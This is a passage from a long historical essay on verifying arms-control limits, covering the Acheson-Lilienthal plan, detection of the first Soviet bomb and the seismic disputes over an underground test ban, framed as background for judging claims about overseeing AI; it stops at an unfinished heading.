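# Dangerous technologies once judged impossible to oversee: what made oversight possible, and what that suggests about AI

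## What it takes to verify a limit, and five ways it can fail

Since 1945 governments have agreed to limit nuclear tests, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, landmines and the gases that destroy the ozone layer. Such a limit is worth little to a state that cannot tell whether the others are keeping it. More than once, ministers, generals and scientists have said that nobody could ever tell, because a bomb was too easy to hide or an underground explosion looked too much like an earthquake. Some of those claims turned out to be wrong, and others still hold. People now make similar claims about limits on artificial intelligence, and the earlier cases can help us judge them.

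The terms come from arms control, where no authority sets their definitions. Experts from 25 countries had to write their own working definition of nuclear disarmament verification for the United Nations report *Group of Governmental Experts to further consider nuclear disarmament verification issues* (2023), because states had never agreed on one. The terms have the following meanings here.

*Verification* means judging from evidence whether a party is keeping to an agreed limit. Officials in Washington verify a missile treaty when they weigh what they know of Russia's forces and decide whether Russia is within the agreed number. *Monitoring* means collecting that evidence, as a seismic station does when it records tremors that might come from a nuclear test. Good instruments can show what happened without settling whether it broke the treaty, though people often confuse monitoring with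 verification. Amy Woolf, in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), a report for the US Congress, called the final evaluation "essentially a political, rather than technical, process".

Every monitoring system has a *detection threshold*, the smallest violation it can reliably notice and identify. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, gives an example from between the world wars. Spies could miss a warship slightly over its permitted tonnage, but the British Admiralty expected them to catch a large excess.

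A *declaration* is a party's own statement of what it holds or does, which inspectors test. UNIDIR's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute, gives the hypothetical example of a state that declares 35,000 troops and must then report figures that fall by a tenth each year. An *on-site inspection* is a visit by foreign or international inspectors to a place where a violation could occur. Under the 1991 START treaty, American and Russian inspectors could arrive at short notice and check that a missile carried no more warheads than its owner had listed. *National technical means* are a state's own remote sensing systems, such as satellites and seismic stations, that it uses to watch another state. For example, an American satellite might photograph Russian missile silos. The superpowers' treaties relied heavily on the term "national technical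 means" but never defined it, and SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, thought in 1985 that this was almost certain to cause friction.

### How much is enough

No treaty is completely verifiable, and none has to be. Paul Nitze, who advised the Reagan administration on arms control, told the Senate in 1988 that the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles gave him "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviet Union could not secretly keep a useful force of them. UNIDIR similarly says that a verification system needs a reasonable chance of finding a militarily significant violation in time for the other parties to act. That chance also has to be high enough that a government considering cheating expects to lose by it.

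Whether a violation is large depends on the limit. One hidden nuclear weapon changes little if two states may each keep a hundred, but it could be decisive if they may keep none, so a ban needs closer monitoring. A ban is also simpler to monitor, because any weapon an inspector finds is a violation and nobody has to count. Negotiators have used this simplicity more than once, but it can obscure the need for closer monitoring.

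The time it takes to build a weapon matters as much as its size. Battleships took years to build, so a rival who learned of one halfway through still had time to start its own. When a state can assemble a weapon in two weeks, its rivals have no such time to respond, however good the inspectors are.

People tend to misjudge how much repeated violations raise the chance of detection. Suppose that monitors have only a 30% chance of detecting any single violation, and that a government plans five. The chance that all five escape detection is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17%, so the monitors have about an 83% chance of catching at least one. Even a poor system is likely to catch a government that needs to cheat repeatedly. The same arithmetic applies to different sources watching a single act, so two sources that each have a 30% chance of detecting it have a 51% chance together.

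Both results hold only if the chances of detection are independent, and a competent cheat will try to prevent that. A method of concealment that defeats the monitors once will probably defeat them again, and in the extreme case five violations are no more likely to be detected than one. The 83% figure also doesn't help if the first violation is the one that matters.

Governments have also disagreed about which violations verification should be able to detect. In the 1970s American officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they could detect militarily significant cheating in time to offset it. The Reagan administration thought this too lax, since Moscow might gain politically from getting away with small violations that posed no military risk to the United States. Its replacement standard, "effective verification", covered those violations too, although Woolf found that the two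 standards looked much alike in Senate testimony.

Detection also has to lead to a response. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?* lists the response to a violation, along with detection and timeliness, among the things an agreement's survival may depend on. During the Cold War, many American analysts doubted that their government would act even if it caught the Soviet Union cheating. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank sceptical of arms control, still argues that Washington goes easy on violators to protect negotiations. A failure to respond may be a good reason to distrust a treaty, but it is not evidence that the treaty cannot be verified, and better sensors would not fix it.

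### Five obstacles

Claims that nobody can check a limit usually rest on one or more of five obstacles.

1. **The forbidden act leaves no trace.** British officials in 1921 took it for granted that the German General Staff would go on drafting plans for a larger army. A plan on paper gives an outsider nothing to see. For practical purposes a trace too faint for the available instruments belongs here too, which means that a better instrument can sometimes remove the obstacle.

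2. **The trace looks like something innocent.** Between the wars a factory that built airliners could turn to bombers, and the United States ruled out direct limits on military aircraft because nobody could verify where the civilian industry ended. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, note that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses to some degree, so this is a matter of how hard the two are to tell apart.

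3. **The trace can be seen only with access that a state refuses.** The refusal may have little to do with national security. By the mid-1980s Soviet leaders had concluded that their own military resisted inspection mostly to cover up waste and incompetence, and they overruled it.

4. **Access would expose valuable secrets.** Here the state has a sound reason to refuse, even if it is complying. Inspectors who come to look for one banned missile may learn how a permitted one works, or how few of them there are.

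5. **The remaining doubt is more than a government will accept.** In early 1963 Washington wanted seven inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and Moscow offered three; as Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out, each figure was a political judgement about tolerable uncertainty.

The obstacles call for different remedies. New sensors may help with a faint or ambiguous trace but do nothing to satisfy a government that has decided to accept no doubt. The obstacles also overlap, and a government that objects to one may really be worried about another.

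### When access helps an enemy

Coe and Vaynman base their account of arms control on the danger of exposing secrets. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, although rivals could in principle negotiate the same division of advantage without paying for the weapons. Coe and Vaynman say the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete because a state can dispel that fear by letting the other side inspect. Their account therefore has to explain why states so seldom allow inspections.

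Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. The watching state makes concessions in return for restraint and withdraws them if it catches the other arming. If one leaves out the discounting of future gains, restraint holds when

[p + d(1 − p)] × S ≥ pG − k

The right side is the temptation to cheat: *p* is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, *G* is the gain from success compared with being punished, and *k* is the cost of trying. The left side is what the cheat stands to lose. *S* is the most that the watching state can offer for restraint, which comes from the arms race or war that both sides avoid, and *d* is the chance that monitoring catches a round of arming that has not yet succeeded. (Successful arming becomes apparent anyway, so *p* appears on the left as well.) With invented values of *p* = 0.1, *k* = 1 and *S* = 10, a *G* of 40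 requires a *d* of about 22%. Doubling *G* to 80 raises the required *d* to about 67%, which is still well short of certainty.

However, raising *d* usually requires more access, which also shows the monitoring state other things, such as where a base is weakly defended, what else a factory makes, and who guards the head of state. Past some point, the monitoring state would gain more from exploiting what it has learned, by attacking or by arming more cleverly, than from keeping the deal. Access therefore has a minimum, below which the monitoring state cannot trust the deal, and a maximum, above which the monitored state is not safe in it. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no deal is possible, even if both states sincerely want one.

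In the model, if access revealed nothing of military use, there would be no ceiling, and some deal would always exist, however great the temptation to cheat. Perfect monitoring would let the watching state respond at least as well as if it had signed nothing, and both sides would save the cost of arming. In their online appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that can both arm, and the main results still hold.

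Their most vivid evidence comes from Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States demanded increasingly thorough inspections for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons while also trying to help Saddam Hussein's domestic opponents overthrow him. Inspectors needed to see Saddam's palaces because they were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office, which concealed the weapons programmes, also protected him. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to such sites, and on captured tapes Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving way to the inspectors would endanger the regime. American officials mostly took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons. In fact Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

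Coe and Vaynman also argue that without this conflict between access and safety, Iraq would have admitted the inspectors and the 2003 war would not have happened. This claim is harder to accept than the rest because it assumes that Washington cared mainly about weapons.

Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit large warships, which spies and newspapers could monitor from outside the shipyards. They failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspectors. Intrusive supervision had worked in defeated Germany, so inspectors could be effective, but Britain resisted inspection because it would have exposed British weakness. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard", which would have shown France that Britain could not back its promises of protection. Coe and Vaynman also describe Cold War negotiations that failed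 at first but succeeded once satellites had improved or the two sides had devised inspections that revealed less.

This is good evidence that the trade-off is real and that officials recognised it at the time, but weaker evidence of how often it was decisive. The three settings were important arms races, accounting for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. This does not mean that fear of exposure caused all of that arming.

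The argument's main limit is that Coe and Vaynman assume both states would gain from a deal, when the main question is often whether they would. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that both sides must be open to a bargain before anyone can usefully discuss how to enforce it. According to New Books Network, Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), argues that a change of leader or social unrest at home can create enough uncertainty to make agreement possible.

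Coe and Vaynman also assume that enough access will always reveal a violation. They write that arming is "not inherently hard to observe", which is fair for battleships and missiles. But if a forbidden act leaves no trace, or only one that looks innocent, inspectors could have access to the whole country and still be unsure whether it happened.

They name three things that should ease the trade-off. A trusted third party can carry out inspections and report only whether the state complied. Better sensors can make entry unnecessary. Open societies should find it easier to make agreements with each other because they have fewer secrets for an inspector to come across.

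### Which cases count

This history includes cases in which officials or experts gave reasons why oversight was infeasible and the later record shows what became of the claim. It leaves out claims made without reasons, because they may only reflect opposition to arms control. Introducing Allan Krass's 1985 book on verification, SIPRI warned that disagreements about verification often conceal disagreements about whether arms control is desirable. Later evidence can support or refute a stated reason, such as that a certain tremor looks like an earthquake, whatever the motive of the person who gave it.

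The cases have to include failures, because anyone who studied only the treaties that worked would conclude that verification always works. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports no known major failure of the strongest widely used verification system for each of three kinds of nuclear agreement: those against the spread of weapons, those limiting American and Russian arsenals, and test bans. Weaker predecessors did fail. The early inspection system against the spread of nuclear weapons repeatedly missed secret facilities, and Iraq came close to a bomb in spite of it. A study that ended before this was discovered would have counted that system as a success. The discovery shocked governments into greatly strengthening it.

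Relying on known violations also creates a bias that no rule for choosing cases can remove. A violation that nobody discovers counts as compliance, so the record overstates how well verification works, most of all where detection is hardest. A clean record is therefore stronger evidence of compliance for large missiles, which are difficult to hide for decades, than for work that fits in an ordinary laboratory.

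## 1945 to 1957: Atomic inspection judged unable to find hidden bombs

The first detailed study of how to police nuclear weapons began in January 1946, five months after Hiroshima. The US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, wanted to know what safeguards his country would need if atomic energy came under international control. A committee chaired by his deputy, Dean Acheson, gave the work to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. The best-known consultant was the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb.

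The consultants first considered a treaty outlawing the bomb, enforced by inspectors, but abandoned the idea within two months. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) concluded unanimously that a ban resting on inspection alone offered "no prospect of security" if governments could still run their own nuclear industries. They still considered inspection a vital part of any system and looked for arrangements that would make it manageable.

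Some of their reasons were technical. Making fuel for a power station and making explosive for a bomb involve the same process for much of the way, so finding a plant does not by itself prove a violation. Inspectors would have to follow the material at every stage from mine to weapon, because no single checkpoint was reliable enough. They would also have to know as much as the people they were inspecting, because otherwise they would not know what to look for if a factory worked on a principle they had never heard of.

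Barnard and the other consultants gave more weight to the human difficulties. They cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium, would need 300 inspectors. Those inspectors would have to check people as well as meters, and keep track of where scientists and probably even students were working. The consultants doubted that able people would want such a job, and thought Americans would resent the prying as much as anyone. Above all, they expected rivalry between countries to wreck the system. If every large country had an industry that could quickly switch to making bombs, each would suspect the others, and that suspicion would give it a reason to start a secret programme.

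Their remedy, in what is now called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, was to transfer the dangerous work from governments to a new UN body, the Atomic Development Authority. According to a summary in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, the authority would own and operate all uranium mining, refining and production of bomb-usable material, and would license and inspect the civilian plants left in national hands. As with any outright ban, if an inspector found a government's own enrichment plant, the plant itself would be a violation. The authority would also do its own research, which would keep its staff up to date and give good scientists a reason to join.

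The plan depended on uranium being the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium can be turned into bomb material, but only with a fairly substantial amount of uranium to start the process. Control could therefore begin at the uranium mines. The consultants wrote that the problem would have been vastly harder if atomic energy could be obtained from clay or iron.

### The Baruch Plan

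Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's choice as American delegate, presented a modified version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. His main addition was that no government should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would release its knowledge in stages and give up its bombs only once control was working. Acheson's committee had estimated that disclosing the facts needed just to debate the plan might save a capable rival up to a year in a five-year effort to build a bomb.

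The United States had the world's only atomic bombs and would not give them up in exchange for a promise that nobody could check. The Soviet Union objected that it would first have to open its territory and surrender its uranium to a body in which America's friends had most of the votes, while the United States kept its weapons until a stage that might never arrive. *Security Council*, a digest of later UN debates, records a Soviet charge that the Americans wanted to monopolise nuclear secrets and gather information. This objection was serious because a survey of a country's uranium mines and nuclear plants would also make a good list of targets.

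Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet Union reversed the order of his plan, offering a draft convention that would ban the bomb first and have existing ones destroyed within three months. Its proposals for control followed only in June 1947, according to documents collected in *The USSR Proposes Disarmament* (Potyarkin and Kortunov, 1986). Looking back in the IAEA Bulletin (1986), the French delegation's scientific adviser saw "a great similarity" between those proposals and the later Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the Western powers rejected them. In November 1948 the General Assembly endorsed the American-backed plan by 40 votes to 6, with the Soviet Union opposed, but without Soviet consent the vote had no effect.

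A better design probably would not have helped. Andrei Gromyko, who had argued the Soviet case at the UN, wrote about forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building a bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. Carl Robichaud, who quotes this in the magazine Asterisk, concludes that neither leader saw the bomb mainly as a common threat. Nobody tried international ownership, so the plan's failure is poor evidence about whether it could have worked.

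### Catching the first Soviet test

While the diplomats argued, nobody in Washington was systematically watching for a Soviet bomb. Lewis Strauss, a banker who had just joined the US Atomic Energy Commission, discovered this in the spring of 1947 and was alarmed. Few others saw the urgency. Oppenheimer and General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, both thought the Soviet Union was a decade away from a bomb, according to *Detecting the Soviet Bomb*, by the Navy scientists Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford.

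Experts also doubted that an unannounced atomic test could be detected. An explosion in the air releases radioactive debris that the wind carries away, and instruments had picked up fallout from American tests thousands of miles away, but their operators had known when to look. Oppenheimer thought that a burst at high altitude would leave particles too few and too small to catch. A panel he chaired in December 1947 had "grave doubts" that suitable instruments existed "either potentially or actually", according to Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb* (2006). He later called the detection programme "nonsense".

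In March 1948, Frederick Henriques, chief scientist of a young Boston company called Tracerlab, calculated that a vaporised bomb would cool and condense into particles big enough for a filter to trap. The Air Force checked this during the US tests in the Pacific that spring. Aircraft thousands of miles away collected usable debris, including tiny metal spheres, while the seismic and acoustic methods did poorly.

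Doubters on a Pentagon research board still controlled the money. They cut the Air Force's request from $30 million to $12 million and then to $6 million, according to Northrup and Rock's official account, written for a CIA journal. In mid-September 1949 the board ordered a stop to further spending. The Air Force had to get the order reversed because its laboratories were already analysing debris from a Soviet bomb.

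On 3 September a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska had brought back a filter paper, exposed for three hours at 18,000 feet, that registered 85 radioactive counts a minute. The system had produced 111 earlier alerts, all with natural causes such as volcanoes. The threshold for an alert was now 50 counts. Under the threshold of 100 used until 1 August, this paper would not have triggered an alert, though a second paper from the same plane, which read 153, would have. The Air Force then sent out 92 special flights, which collected more than 500 radioactive samples.

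Chemists worked out the date from the rates at which different isotopes decay. Fission produces isotopes in known proportions, and each then disappears at its own fixed pace. If two of them have half-lives of *a* and *b* days, then after *t* days

ratio now = ratio at the start × 2^(−t(1/a − 1/b))

Molybdenum-99, for example, has a half-life of about 2.75 days, and barium-140 has one of about 12.75 days. Ten days after an explosion, 8% of the molybdenum and 58% of the barium remain, so the ratio of molybdenum to barium has fallen to about 14% of its starting value. A chemist who measures this ratio can calculate the time since the explosion without knowing how big the bomb was or how much of the cloud the filter caught.

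The method could also distinguish a bomb from a reactor accident, the main innocent explanation. A bomb makes its fission products all at once, so different pairs of isotopes would give the same age, while a reactor makes them over weeks or months, so the ages would differ. Invention & Technology reports that Tracerlab put the explosion at midnight Greenwich time on 29 August, an hour before it happened. The Air Force's formal finding gave a more cautious range of 27 to 30 August.

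Other evidence supported this finding. Navy chemists also found fresh fission products in rainwater collected from aluminium roofs they had set up in Washington and at Kodiak, Alaska. They had requested $80,000 for the roofs. British aircraft sampled the cloud north of Scotland. The debris contained a mixture of plutonium and uranium that pointed to a bomb much like the one dropped on Nagasaki. A review panel that included Oppenheimer accepted the result, and Truman announced the test on 23 September.

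The United States learned of the explosion within weeks, but the CIA had done much worse at forecasting it. On 20 September one of the agency's offices repeated its standing estimate that the first Soviet bomb was most likely in mid-1953, almost four years too late. Burr (2009), who edited the declassified papers for the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, notes that the earliest date thought possible had been mid-1950. Soviet secrecy was partly to blame, but the analysts had also overlooked information from the agency's own spies about a factory in East Germany making purified calcium, which the Soviet programme needed to produce uranium metal.

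### Stocks already made

By 1955 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had all been making bomb material for years, so inspections could no longer begin when almost none existed. In a disarmament plan put forward on 10 May, the Soviet Union acknowledged the resulting "possibilities beyond the reach of international control" for making atomic and hydrogen weapons in secret, and warned that a potential aggressor could build up a stock for a surprise attack. The plan relied instead on control posts at places such as railway junctions, where foreign inspectors could see an army gathering.

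Western governments agreed about the difficulty. Burr (2010) quotes President Eisenhower's remark that "it is not technically feasible to ban the bomb now". At the United Nations' *First Committee, 806th Meeting* (1955), Percy Spender of Australia told delegates that nobody had yet devised an inspection method to discover how much nuclear material a country had made in the past. Moscow and the West disagreed about what to do next. Brazil's delegate said that Moscow conceded there was no effective system of control but still wanted to negotiate a full disarmament treaty, while the West wanted to build confidence and controls first. Britain's Anthony Nutting added that inspectors at railway stations could not tell whether an army was shrinking, and would need to enter barracks and arms factories to find out.

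Past production is harder to check than present production, partly because a working plant is conspicuous. It uses power, gives off heat and employs people, and an inspector can measure what goes in and comes out. Finished plutonium is easier to hide. It can sit in a small shielded store for decades, and it barely decays in that time because its half-life is about 24,000 years. To check past production, the inspector has to rely on old records, which the owner may have falsified, and on estimates of how hard each reactor once ran.

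Measurement errors also accumulate. Suppose a country makes 500 kilograms of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure its output to within 5%. The uncertainty for one year is 25 kilograms, enough for about four bombs of the Nagasaki type, which used roughly 6 kilograms each. If the country had already produced plutonium at that rate for twenty years when inspectors arrived, and they could estimate the total to within 5%, the uncertainty would be 500 kilograms, enough for more than eighty bombs. In practice, their estimates of past production would probably be less accurate than their measurements of new output.

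Air sampling helped somewhat. Lehman (2016), in *Nuclear Fallout and US Weapons Policy 1940 1964*, calls the Air Force's data on Soviet plutonium stocks remarkably accurate. But even a good national total has a margin of error and doesn't show where the bombs are. Scientists later learned to reconstruct some past production from physical traces, and inspectors later checked South Africa's account of its dismantled arsenal, but negotiators in 1955 could not draw on either.

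### Open Skies

At the Geneva summit in July 1955, Eisenhower turned to surprise attack, a danger that inspectors could do more about. He proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange blueprints of their military installations and let each other photograph them from the air. The offer soon became known as Open Skies. Although aerial photographs could not reveal a bomb hidden in a cellar, they could show bombers massing at an airfield.

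The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev dismissed the idea as espionage. Even if the offer was sincere, he had a point, because anyone could already buy maps of the United States and read about its bases in the newspapers. The Soviet Union therefore stood to learn much less than it would reveal.

Neither side refused completely. In November 1955 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, said he would consider aerial photography at the concluding stage of disarmament, and Eisenhower accepted the Soviet idea of ground posts if aerial inspection came with it. As in 1946, they disagreed about whether openness or disarmament should come first. Within a few years, satellites were photographing Soviet territory without Soviet permission.

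By 1957 American proposals had adjusted to what could be monitored. In the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, April 20, 1957* (1957), Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, described a first step that would end the production of new nuclear material for weapons and put some limit on testing. The proposal did not cover existing material, and he reported that the Russians were worried the United States could go on turning its stocks into bombs. American aircraft over the Pacific had picked up traces of an explosion in Kazakhstan five days after it happened, but no instrument could show whether a locked warehouse in the same country held a bomb. Half a century later, the National Academies' *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) still ranked undeclared weapons and material as the largest challenge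 for monitoring.

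## 1957 to 1963: Underground nuclear tests judged indistinguishable from earthquakes

By 1957 American aircraft could pick up the debris of a Soviet test within days. On 19 September of that year, the United States set off the first nuclear explosion to leave all its radioactive debris underground. The test, called RAINIER, took place in Nevada and had a yield of 1.7 kilotons (1,700 tons of TNT), roughly a ninth of the Hiroshima bomb's. The United States tested underground to avoid fallout, not to hide the explosion. Fallout had become a public worry, and in 1956 test crews had waited up to three weeks for a safe wind.

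When the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began to discuss a ban on all nuclear tests in 1958, their scientists broadly agreed that instruments could detect tests in the lower atmosphere and the oceans. But underground explosions and earthquakes both shake the ground, and the scientists disagreed about whether anyone could tell a small underground test from a small earthquake. They had only one contained underground test, RAINIER, to learn from.

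The US Atomic Energy Commission first announced that instruments had detected RAINIER no more than 250 miles (400 kilometres) away. After scientists who knew better protested, the commission raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres because a station in Alaska had recorded the explosion. Richards and Zavales (1996) point out in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, a history of the technical arguments over a comprehensive test ban treaty, that the Alaskan record was less helpful than it sounded. About ten earthquakes a day are as strong as RAINIER was, so the record contains many other signals of the same size from the same 24 hours. Analysts who did not know when the bomb had gone off would first have had to work out which signals at which stations came from the same event.

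### First motion

The fastest waves from an explosion or an earthquake are P-waves, which travel through the earth's interior much as sound travels through air. In 1958 experts accepted only one way to tell the two apart using these waves, a test seismologists called "first motion". An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, so the ground at every distant seismic station should first move up. An earthquake usually happens when blocks of rock slip past each other, which pushes rock outward in two quarters of the compass and pulls it inward in the other two, so at some stations the ground should first move down.

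First motion could identify most earthquakes, but it could never show that an event was a bomb. A clear downward first motion was almost certain proof of an earthquake. Upward first motion at every station proved less, because all the stations might lie in the two quarters where an earthquake also pushes outward. If stations are scattered at random around an earthquake, each has about an even chance of recording an upward first motion, so the chance that all *n* stations do so is (1/2)ⁿ, or one in eight for three stations and one in 32 for five.

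It also depended on seeing the very start of the wave. Wind, storms and machinery keep the ground moving slightly all the time, and a P-wave often begins as a faint tremor that grows. The first swing from a large explosion stands out from this background, but the noise hides the first swing from a small one. An analyst who then mistakes a later swing for the first may get the direction wrong.

In the spring of 1958 a US government panel chaired by the physicist Hans Bethe estimated how many seismic events inspectors would have to investigate under a test ban treaty. Its technical appendices, circulated to the National Security Council (Lay (1958), *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*), put the number of Soviet and Chinese earthquakes resembling explosions of 1 to 5 kilotons at about 2,100 a year. With 43 new seismic stations in the two countries, analysts could identify about 85% of these as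 natural. Inspectors would have to investigate the other 300 or so on the ground. If they looked only at events equivalent to 5 kilotons or more, there would be 35 a year.

Even an on-site inspection might not determine whether an event was an earthquake or a nuclear test. Seismic signals would locate the event only to within about five miles, leaving nearly 80 square miles to search, and the solid debris from the RAINIER test lay in a shell only 55 feet in radius. Inspectors would have to look for roads, tunnels and unusual activity, and then perhaps drill.

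The appendices also contain a CIA comment that stations and inspection teams inside the Soviet Union would "greatly increase our overt and covert intelligence collection capabilities" against unrelated targets, which the CIA called a bonus. Soviet officials had not seen this comment, but they complained throughout the talks that inspection was a cover for espionage, and they were right that it would give the United States an opportunity to spy.

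### The Conference of Experts

Scientists from four Western and four Eastern countries met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958 to work out how to monitor a test ban. Eisenhower had called such studies "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". The Soviet side took this to mean that a treaty would follow, while the American side thought the experts were there to find out whether one was feasible.

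The delegates first considered existing stations. Western delegates estimated that these could detect and identify 5% of events equivalent to 1 kiloton or more, 50% of those of 5 kilotons or more, and 90% of those of 20 kilotons or more. The chief Soviet delegate, the geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov, proposed 100 to 110 new control posts but wanted to rely on existing earthquake stations to monitor underground tests. The Western experts objected that the host government would run many of those stations and could make an upward first motion appear downward on the record by switching a few wires.

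Two American physicists, Richard Latter and Harold Brown, then calculated that identifying 90% of events down to 1 kiloton would take about 650 stations worldwide, if five stations had to record a readable first motion for each event. Fedorov refused to consider so many. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 land posts and ten ships, which he expected to identify 90% of events from 5 kilotons up. Both sides accepted this compromise, which cut the number of posts by about three quarters by raising the threshold fivefold. It would leave about 20 events a year for inspectors to examine by the Soviet estimate, or 100 by the American one.

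Herbert Scoville, the CIA's assistant director for scientific intelligence, thought the Soviet delegates had behaved like people who wanted a working system. He notes in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* that they pressed for sensitivity down to 1 kiloton, which would have been odd if Moscow planned to cheat. They also gave way on sampling flights with foreign observers aboard, 15 to 20 manned posts inside the Soviet Union, and the principle of inspection. But they insisted on a veto over each inspection, while the West wanted every unidentified event to lead to one.

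### One set of data, two readings

In October 1958, just before diplomatic negotiations began, the United States carried out a series of nuclear tests called HARDTACK II. Several were underground, and two of these, BLANCA and LOGAN, were especially useful to seismologists. In January 1959 American negotiators told their Soviet counterparts that, based on the test results, the Geneva network would meet its 90% standard only for explosions of about 20 kilotons or more, not 5.

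The main reason was that seismologists had overestimated the magnitude of RAINIER. Its best-recorded signals had come from stations with unusually strong readings, and American seismologists now lowered the estimate from 4.25 to 4.06. This meant that a bomb of a given yield resembled a smaller earthquake than they had thought, and small earthquakes are much more common. According to estimates of the time, the Soviet Union had about 100 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75 and 600 above magnitude 4.0. The new tests also suggested that a first motion had to be three times as large as the background noise to be reliable, rather than twice as large, as the experts had assumed.

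Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that probably 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year were indistinguishable from a 5-kiloton explosion, with 100 to 500 of them in the Soviet Union and China. Richards and Zavales call this estimate badly wrong. By the early 1970s, seismologists had found better ways to tell the two apart, and the number for the Soviet Union and China was about zero.

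Soviet diplomats refused for months to discuss the HARDTACK II data. When experts from both countries met to discuss it in November and December 1959, they disagreed about almost everything. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, followed the argument through the verbatim records. The Soviet scientists left out readings from stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres away, where the earth's structure weakens the waves, and from two Californian stations with low values. The Americans kept all the readings. As a result, the Soviet average magnitude for the BLANCA test was 5.1, while the American average was 4.8.

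Each delegation then fitted a line relating magnitude *M* to yield *Y* in kilotons:

American: M = 3.65 + log Y

Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

At 20 kilotons, close to BLANCA's yield, the lines give nearly equal magnitudes, 4.95 and 5.07, but at 1 kiloton they give 3.65 and 4.2. The delegations disagreed most about small explosions, for which they had the least evidence and which mattered most to the treaty. In 1958 the experts had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year worldwide were stronger than a 1-kiloton explosion. The Americans now said 25,000, and the Soviet scientists eventually said 3,000.

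Neither line has held up well. A formula for the Nevada site published in 1981, which Richards and Zavales quote, puts a 1-kiloton explosion at magnitude 3.92, almost exactly halfway between the two. At the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, where the rock transmits the waves better, a 1992 formula gives 4.45, which is higher than even the Soviet scientists had claimed. (The comparison is rough, because seismologists used several magnitude scales that did not quite match.)

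An early hint of this came in March 1960, when Soviet engineers fired 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia and reported that the seismic waves were as strong as those a 5-kiloton explosion would produce under RAINIER's conditions. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, said he did not accept the report because it lacked confirming details. Richards and Zavales think the report was about right.

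Barth found that on every disputed point a scientist's nationality predicted his position. For example, no Soviet delegate defended the American seismograph and no American criticised it. Yet Barth saw no sign in the records that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, and the American delegates' instructions did not tell them to disagree. Fedorov wanted to protect the 1958 agreement because a treaty depended on it. The Americans distrusted Moscow and wanted a system with a margin of safety. With so few data points, each group could use defensible methods and still reach the answer that suited its government.

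### The big hole

The Americans brought more bad news to the same meeting. A bomb packed tightly into rock crushes and permanently deforms it, which sends out a strong seismic wave. In 1959 Latter and colleagues at RAND argued that if the bomb went off in a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls would be too low to cause this damage. The rock would spring back, and much less of the energy would leave as seismic waves. They called the effect decoupling and calculated that it could shrink the signal by a factor of up to 300.

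According to Barth, the work began at the suggestion of Edward Teller, the weapons physicist who led scientific opposition to a test ban. Bethe wanted a ban, but he presented the theory with Latter and defended it. He later wrote that "the Russians seemed stunned by the theory of the big hole", which implied that Americans thought them capable of cheating on a massive scale. Some Soviet scientists replied that a cavity would make no difference or might strengthen the signal. Richards and Zavales report that the Soviet delegation eventually accepted the theory but said nobody had shown that it would work in practice.

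Exploding a bomb in a large cavity did weaken its seismic waves, though less than predicted. In 1966 the United States exploded 0.38 kilotons in a cavity in a Mississippi salt dome, in a test named Sterling, and measured a reduction by a factor of about 70. The predicted factor of 300 measured something slightly different. *Use of Large Cavities to Reduce Seismic Waves from Underground Explosions* explains that it came from comparing a calculated explosion in a salt cavity with RAINIER, a test in volcanic rock, while the Sterling figure compares two explosions in salt.

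The National Academies' *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) rejects the common reading of the measurement, that a 70-kiloton test could pass for a 1-kiloton one, because nobody could fully decouple an explosion that large. American engineers had trouble with even small cavities. In 1962 they planned one for a test of only 100 tons and allowed a year and $3.2 million for it. By 1965 they had spent more than that without starting on the cavity, even though they were not trying to keep the work secret.

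### Teller's bootlegger

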